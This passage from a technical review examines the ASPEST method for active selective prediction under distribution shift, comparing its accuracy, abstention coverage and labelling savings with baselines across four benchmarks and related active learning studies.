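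Whether abstention widens the accuracy gap between Africa and other regions on FMoW-WILDS depends on how well the model ranks its right answers above its wrong ones on African images. Suppose that in every region the model accepts 60% of its right answers and 16% of its wrong ones, as Chen and colleagues' network does overall. Selective accuracy would then be 64% in Africa and 83% elsewhere, a slightly smaller gap than without abstention, though the model would answer only 30% of the African images compared with 41% of the others. If it instead accepted 40% of its wrong answers in Africa, selective accuracy there would be 42%, and the gap would be much wider than without abstention. Chen and colleagues' pooled results are compatible with either case, since African images are only 12% of the test set.

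*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found that abstention can work well when a model starts out equally accurate for every group. According to the survey, the paper used group DRO to try to achieve this. Equal accuracy would be hard to reach on FMoW-WILDS, where Crasto and Rolf's version of group DRO still left the worst region 15 points below the average. It may be impossible on Amazon-WILDS, because some reviewers' words reveal less about their ratings than others' do.

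## Experiments that buy labels from the new domain

Without target labels, abstention leaves people with most of the work on every benchmark except CINIC-10. Chen and colleagues tested how much of that work a small labelling budget could remove. On all four benchmarks, their method, ASPEST, has a higher AUACC than every standard baseline they tried, though usually by about a point or less.

### The protocol

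Every method starts with the same source-trained network and all the target inputs, without their labels. Each method has a budget of M labels, split over ten rounds. In each round it selects M/10 inputs, receives their labels from the dataset and retrains. M is 100, 500 or 1,000 for SVHN and 500, 1,000 or 2,000 for the other benchmarks. The scores cover only the target inputs whose labels the method did not receive.

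Retraining minimises the average loss on the labelled examples from the new domain plus the average loss on the source data. Keeping the source data prevents the network from overfitting to a handful of labels or forgetting what it learned before. The two averages count equally, so with a budget of 100, the ten SVHN labels in the first round count as much as all 60,000 MNIST images, and each one has 6,000 times the weight of an MNIST image.

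Chen and colleagues ran each experiment three times with different random seeds. The single network's results without labels are identical across runs, so all three apparently used the same source model. The reported spreads therefore leave out variation between source models.

ASPEST's main settings were tuned on a separate shift, from photographs to infographics in DomainNet, and kept the same everywhere else. This is a realistic test, because an operator with few target labels can't spare many for tuning.

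### Rules for choosing labels

The baselines combine two ways of abstaining, softmax response from one network and an ensemble of five, with seven selection rules each. One rule is uniform random choice, and the others fall into three groups:

- Uncertainty rules select the inputs with the lowest confidence, highest entropy or smallest margin. For ensembles there is also Avg-KLD, which selects inputs on which the networks disagree most.
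- The diversity rule, k-Center-Greedy, repeatedly selects the input whose features are farthest from those already chosen. It is used only with the single network.
- Hybrid rules combine both aims. CLUE groups inputs by their features, giving uncertain ones more weight, and selects from each group. BADGE selects a varied set of inputs that would each change the network's last layer a lot.

Chen and colleagues argue that abstention creates a trade-off for these rules. Labelling examples near the decision boundary raises accuracy but can leave the network overconfident elsewhere, while labelling widely spread examples causes less overconfidence but raises accuracy less.

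### How ASPEST works

ASPEST selects by uncertainty and tries to limit the overconfidence in other ways:

1. It starts with the same five networks as the deep ensemble, which train for 1,000 more steps on source data. Every 200 steps, it records each network's class probabilities for all target inputs. The average of these 25 sets of probabilities is called a checkpoint ensemble.
2. It selects the M/10 unlabelled inputs with the smallest margin in the averaged probabilities and obtains their labels.
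3. It discards the old average and fine-tunes all five networks on the source data and every target label bought so far. A new average adds each network's probabilities every five epochs.
4. It finds the target inputs with an average confidence of at least 0.9 but below 1, and draws a random sample of them, at most a tenth the size of the target set. The networks then train to reproduce the averaged probabilities on this sample, again alongside the source data. This is self-training, and the probabilities are soft pseudo-labels.
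5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget is spent. The last average supplies both the predictions and the confidence scores.

Fine-tuning makes a network more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Earlier checkpoints are often less confident in those wrong answers, so including them lowers the average confidence.

Soft pseudo-labels limit overconfidence in a similar way. If the average gives an image a 92% probability of being a 3 and 8% of being an 8, ordinary self-training would label it "3" and train the network towards 100%. The soft label trains it towards 92% instead, which does less harm if the digit is really an 8.

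ASPEST's final output is a table of probabilities for the inputs it was given, so it suits an operator with a fixed batch to classify. To classify images that arrive later, the operator would need to have saved the networks as well as their averaged outputs.

### Gains over the baselines

The table shows AUACC in percent. Each baseline column gives the highest score among fourteen methods. The last column gives scores for ensembles that also use domain adaptation, either domain-adversarial training or a variant called CDAN.

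| Target | Labels | ASPEST | Best standard baseline | Best ensemble with domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 100 | 88.84 | 79.36 | 82.14 |
| SVHN | 500 | 96.62 | 94.31 | 95.40 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 98.06 | 97.00 | 97.60 |
| CINIC-10 | 500 | 90.95 | 90.74 | 90.89 |
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 91.60 | 91.30 | 91.34 |
| CINIC-10 | 2,000 | 92.33 | 92.10 | 92.11 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 500 | 71.12 | 70.59 | 71.17 |
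| FMoW-WILDS | 1,000 | 74.25 | 73.62 | 73.83 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 2,000 | 79.93 | 78.88 | 78.65 |
| Amazon-WILDS | 500 | 77.69 | 76.63 | 77.62 |
| Amazon-WILDS | 1,000 | 78.35 | 77.62 | 78.39 |
| Amazon-WILDS | 2,000 | 79.51 | 78.62 | 78.86 |

The paper's abstract cites the 9.5-point gain on SVHN with 100 labels as its example. That gain comes from the most artificial of the four shifts, and it falls to about one point with 1,000 labels. On the other three benchmarks, the lead over the best standard baseline ranges from 0.2 to 1.1 points.

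Comparing ASPEST with the best of fourteen baselines is a demanding test, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which baseline would do best. With 500 labels, ASPEST beats one fixed baseline, the ensemble with margin selection, by 0.4 points on CINIC-10, 0.9 on FMoW-WILDS, 1.5 on Amazon-WILDS and 2.3 on SVHN.

However, the standard baselines are at a disadvantage because they use unlabelled target inputs only to decide what to label, whereas ASPEST trains on them in its self-training step. Domain adaptation lets the ensembles train on these inputs too. With 500 labels, this removes most of ASPEST's lead on the three benchmarks other than SVHN, where the best adapted ensemble comes within 0.1 points of ASPEST. With larger budgets, most of the lead remains, except on Amazon-WILDS with 1,000 labels, where the two are about level. The adapted ensembles also had a longer first stage of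 training, which may have helped them.

AUACC understates one of ASPEST's advantages on FMoW-WILDS. With 500 labels, ASPEST leads the BADGE ensemble by only 0.5 points of AUACC, but it reaches 70% accuracy at 53.05% coverage, compared with 47.39% for BADGE, and its accuracy at 70% coverage is 3.5 points higher. A lead of about three points between 53% and 70% coverage would by itself add 0.5 points to AUACC. So unless the lead vanishes above 70% coverage, ASPEST must be less accurate than BADGE somewhere at lower coverage, where each model gives only its most confident answers. An operator who wants the model to answer only a fifth of the images might therefore do better with BADGE.

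### The 100-label result on SVHN

The large gain on SVHN depends on requesting labels a few at a time. Chen and colleagues repeated the 100-label experiment with different numbers of rounds and measured AUACC.

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPEST | 62.53 | 75.08 | 81.57 | 88.84 | 91.26 |
| Ensemble with margin selection | 69.85 | 75.25 | 78.41 | 78.59 | 76.84 |

When all 100 labels arrive at once, ASPEST does worse than the simpler ensemble, probably because self-training needs reasonably good predictions to learn from. With ten rounds, accuracy is only 24.91% after the first ten labels, then rises to 50.94% after 40 and 71.14% after 100. Twenty rounds of five labels do even better, but the annotator must wait for the networks to retrain after every five images. On the easiest DomainNet shift, from photographs to clip art, the number of rounds makes much less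 difference.

The 88.84 may also be a lucky result. It comes from five networks, a confidence threshold of 0.9 and equal weight for source and target data. Changing any one of these settings to the next value tested, up or down, gives a lower score:

| Setting | Next value down | Default | Next value up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 84.94 | 88.84 | 84.51 |
| Confidence threshold | 85.40 | 88.84 | 87.67 |
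| Weight of source data | 86.46 | 88.84 | 85.46 |

Five networks beat both four and six by about four points for no obvious reason, and eight networks score 88.59. The six neighbouring scores average 85.7, so chance may account for around three points of the headline gain. The remaining gain is still much larger than the gain on any other benchmark.

An ablation, in which the experimenters remove one part of a method at a time, shows what each part contributes.

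| AUACC | SVHN, 100 labels | SVHN, 500 labels | Clip art, 500 labels | Clip art, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with margin selection | 78.59 | 94.31 | 68.85 | 71.29 |
| Checkpoints only | 78.09 | 94.25 | 69.59 | 72.45 |
| Self-training only | 83.78 | 96.54 | 69.94 | 72.20 |
| Both (ASPEST) | 88.84 | 96.62 | 71.61 | 73.27 |

In the ablation on SVHN, checkpoints add nothing without self-training, and with 500 labels self-training alone accounts for nearly all the improvement. On clip art, checkpoints and self-training both help. The ablation doesn't include CINIC-10, FMoW-WILDS or Amazon-WILDS. In a smaller test on Amazon reviews, with 100 labels acquired in one round, self-training raised AUACC from 76.24% to 76.80%.

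### Overconfidence after retraining

Chen and colleagues also counted how often a network misclassified a target image with a reported confidence of 1. These figures are for SVHN with 100 labels. The last column, calculated from accuracy and AUACC, scores each method's ranking from 0 for a random order to 100 for the best order its accuracy allows.

| Method | Accuracy | Wrong with confidence 1 | AUACC | Ranking, 0 to 100 |
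|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, lowest confidence | 45.29% | 16.91% | 64.14% | 53 |
| One network, entropy | 45.78% | 36.84% | 65.88% | 56 |
| One network, margin | 58.10% | 13.18% | 76.79% | 59 |
| One network, k-Center-Greedy | 32.68% | 0.04% | 48.83% | 44 |
| One network, CLUE | 55.22% | 9.47% | 73.15% | 55 |
| One network, BADGE | 56.55% | 8.37% | 76.06% | 61 |
| ASPEST | 71.82% | 0.10% | 88.84% | 72 |

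ASPEST improves both accuracy and the ranking, so higher accuracy only partly explains its higher AUACC. The diversity rule has the fewest extremely confident errors but the worst ranking, so avoiding a confidence of 1 is not enough to make a confidence score useful.

Errors with a confidence of exactly 1 are a problem for abstention because no threshold can separate them from correct answers with the same score. The model has to accept all of these answers or none. Softmax never quite reaches 1 in theory, but a computer rounds it to 1 when the other probabilities are tiny. The resulting ties probably explain why six of the seven single-network methods have 0.00% coverage at 90% accuracy with 100 labels, even though the untouched source network reached 0.08%. The logit margin that Liang and colleagues proposed could break many of these ties, because two answers with confidence 1 can have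 different logits. Some of ASPEST's advantage at this budget may therefore come from a rounding problem that has a simpler solution.

Retraining one network also reduced coverage on Amazon-WILDS. With no target labels, the source network reached 80% accuracy at 26.79% coverage. After 500 labels, coverage was lower under all seven selection rules, ranging from 4.15% to 22.58%, and it was still lower under all seven after 1,000. For entropy selection with 500 labels, the reported mean of 5.55% and spread of 7.8 points would result if two runs had no coverage and the third had about 17%. Accuracy rose slightly, so an operator who measured only accuracy could miss the drop in coverage.

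### Do the benchmarks agree on the best method?

The most consistent result is that an ensemble of five networks beats a single network. Six selection rules were tested with both, and the ensemble has the higher AUACC in all 72 comparisons across the four benchmarks and their budgets. With 500 or 1,000 labels, an ensemble trained on randomly chosen labels also beats the best single network trained on carefully chosen ones, on every benchmark. Someone with enough computing power for five networks may therefore gain more from using an ensemble than from a better selection rule.

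The benchmarks agree much less about which labels to buy. The next table ranks the ensemble baselines by AUACC with 1,000 labels.

| Selection rule | SVHN | CINIC-10 | FMoW-WILDS | Amazon-WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 4= | 1 | 4 |
| BADGE | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Avg-KLD | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest confidence | 4 | 4= | 5 | 5 |
| CLUE | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Uniform | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Entropy | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

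SVHN and FMoW-WILDS give similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.82, and CINIC-10 and Amazon-WILDS give almost identical ones. Between benchmarks from different pairs, the correlation is only 0.2 to 0.3. This pattern doesn't hold with 500 labels, where the correlation between CINIC-10 and Amazon-WILDS is slightly negative and Avg-KLD falls from third to last on SVHN. Many of the differences between methods are also tiny. On CINIC-10 with 1,000 labels, only 0.13 points separate second place from sixth.

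Choosing labels uniformly at random is often hard to beat. On SVHN with 100 labels, the best standard baseline is the ensemble with uniform selection, at 79.36%, though its lead over margin selection is within the spread between runs. On Amazon-WILDS with 500 labels, uniform selection scores 76.20%, compared with 76.63% for the best rule. A selection rule can also do worse than uniform selection, as CLUE does by 1.3 points on FMoW-WILDS with 2,000 labels. Margin selection does 1.9 points better than uniform selection in the same test, so a good rule can help on that dataset with a larger label budget.

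### How much human work the labels save

People have to handle the M inputs they label plus the unlabelled inputs on which the model abstains. AUACC doesn't measure this total. The table gives it at each benchmark's target accuracy, calculated from the published coverages and rounded to the nearest ten.

| Benchmark and target accuracy | One network, no labels | Ensemble, no labels | ASPEST, 500 labels | ASPEST, 1,000 labels | ASPEST, 2,000 labels |
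|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 90% | 26,010 | 26,000 | 3,250 | 1,330 | not tested |
| CINIC-10, 90% | 12,770 | 13,010 | 12,190 | 11,630 | 11,290 |
| FMoW-WILDS, 70% | 14,950 | 13,800 | 10,650 | 9,470 | 6,720 |
| Amazon-WILDS, 80% | 16,470 | 14,440 | 14,040 | 13,690 | 13,120 |

On CINIC-10, 1,000 labels raise the share of all 30,000 images that the model answers from 57.43% to 61.23%. People then label 1,000 images for training and review another 10,630, instead of reviewing 12,770, a net saving of about 1,140 reviews. The second 1,000 labels save only about 340 more.

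On SVHN, the same number of labels raises the share of images answered from 0.08% to 94.91% and avoids almost 24,700 reviews. Most of this gain comes from classifying house numbers more accurately. After retraining, ASPEST is 89.20% accurate without abstaining, so it can reach 90% by declining only about 330 images.

The paper's comparison with ordinary active learning makes the benefit of ASPEST look larger than it is. It lists margin selection with 1,000 labels as failing to reach 90% accuracy, because the network must classify every image and is 82.26% accurate. When allowed to abstain, the same network reaches 90% accuracy at 82.19% coverage of the unlabelled images. The strongest baseline, an ensemble with margin selection, reaches it at 92.75% coverage, and ASPEST reaches it at 98.70%, about six points higher. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining labels with abstention.

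The savings are also smaller when compared with an unlabelled ensemble. On Amazon-WILDS, ASPEST with 1,000 labels saves about 2,780 reviews compared with one network but only 750 compared with an ensemble. Saving fewer than one review per label may not justify ten rounds of retraining. FMoW-WILDS is the best case among the more realistic shifts. The first 1,000 labels save about 4,330 reviews compared with the ensemble, and the next 1,000 save another 2,750.

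These savings add errors, because the model gets some of the extra images wrong. If people always answer correctly, moving 1,140 CINIC-10 images from people to a model with 90% accuracy adds about 114 errors. The calculation also assumes that the operator has found the right threshold, which requires target labels in addition to those used for training. The CINIC-10 estimate is more uncertain still, because the target sample may include CIFAR-10 images.

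### Other active learning studies

Tamkin and colleagues tested uncertainty selection on Amazon-WILDS with even fewer labels. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a bigger version of the language model used with ASPEST, on ten labelled reviews and then added 90 more, two at a time. Besides the small accuracy gains described earlier, selecting the least confident reviews matched the final accuracy of random selection with 1.3 times fewer labels. However, the labelled reviews were written by the training reviewers, and only the test reviews were by new people. The experiment therefore shows that well-chosen source labels can help with new reviewers, but it doesn't test whether an operator should buy labels for the new reviewers' own reviews.

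Their preliminary runs on FMoW-WILDS found that uncertainty selection did about as well as random selection or worse, even with a network pretrained on a large set of web photographs. They suggest that satellite images may differ too much from those photographs, and that a specialised model would be needed. Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with this. With one network, selecting the least confident satellite images changed AUACC by between −0.2 and +0.4 points relative to uniform selection. Margin selection and BADGE did better, so the failure may have as much to do with the lowest-confidence rule as with the images. In a task with 62 classes, a very low top probability often means that the network cannot identify the image at all, whereas a small margin can mean that two classes are both plausible.

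Mussmann and colleagues studied expected error reduction, which selects the label that should most reduce the model's errors on other inputs. The original method retrains the classifier for every candidate and every label it might have, which is impractical for deep networks. They approximate it by running one network many times with different random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Each run gives slightly different predictions, and inputs whose predictions change together are informative about each other. The score for candidate i is

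score(i) = −Σ_j H(Y_j | Y_i),

where H(Y_j | Y_i) is the uncertainty that would remain about the label of another input j if someone revealed the label of i. A higher score is better.

Suppose half of the runs classify a satellite image and ten similar ones as schools, and the other half classify all eleven as hospitals. One label would settle all eleven. Now suppose every run gives another image a 50% chance of being a school and 50% of being a hospital. Entropy selection ranks the two images equally, but a label for the second would give no information about any other image. Expected error reduction selects the first. Favouring such images could be useful for Amazon reviews, where many uncertain ratings reflect personal habits that the text doesn't reveal, but the experiments covered only images.

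They ran 14 experiments, one with a shift and one without on each of seven datasets. Their main version was best or tied for best in 12. It beat random selection ten times and tied four times, counting a win only when the gap exceeded the spread between runs. On FMoW-WILDS, no method that finished did better. BADGE had not finished after 14 days, although Chen and colleagues completed their BADGE runs on smaller versions of the satellite images. Of the 93 comparisons with other methods, 58 were ties, which fits the unstable rankings in the ASPEST experiments. The study measured accuracy without abstention, so a method that did well in it could still produce poor confidence scores.

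### Wrong labels, accuracy targets and missing groups

All the ASPEST results assume that annotators make no mistakes. Chen and colleagues warn that inaccurate or biased labels could affect both the classifier and its abstention, but they did not test this. Tamkin and colleagues list nearly noise-free labelling as a condition for active learning to work. ASPEST may be especially sensitive to mistakes in early rounds. With a budget of 100, one wrong label in the first round makes up a tenth of the target loss, and self-training can spread the mistake to similar inputs. A simple test would replace some of the annotators' labels with wrong ones, particularly for blurred digits and ambiguous buildings, and measure how quickly ASPEST's lead shrinks.

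For Amazon reviews, the savings in the table would also be smaller with outside annotators, who would have to guess the reviewers' ratings.

The results are also hard to apply because the accuracy targets are lower for harder datasets. This avoids a table full of zeros, but users may need the same accuracy on harder images. A mapping agency that needs 90% accuracy can't tell from the result at the 70% target how much labelling would help. After 1,000 labels, ASPEST is 52.42% accurate on the unlabelled satellite images, so even a perfect ranking could reach 90% accuracy at no more than 58% coverage.

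ASPEST does not report scores by region or reviewer, so it is unknown which of them benefit from the labels. On FMoW-WILDS, uniform selection would use about 117 of 1,000 labels on African images, while uncertainty selection might use more because they are harder for the model. Self-training could have the opposite effect because it uses only predictions with at least 90% confidence, which may come mostly from regions where the model already does well. For Amazon reviews, Tamkin and colleagues found a larger accuracy gain for the reviewer at the 10th percentile than on average, but with a different model and labels from other people. Scoring ASPEST's existing predictions for each reviewer could show whether it also helps the reviewers for whom the model is least accurate, without collecting more labels.
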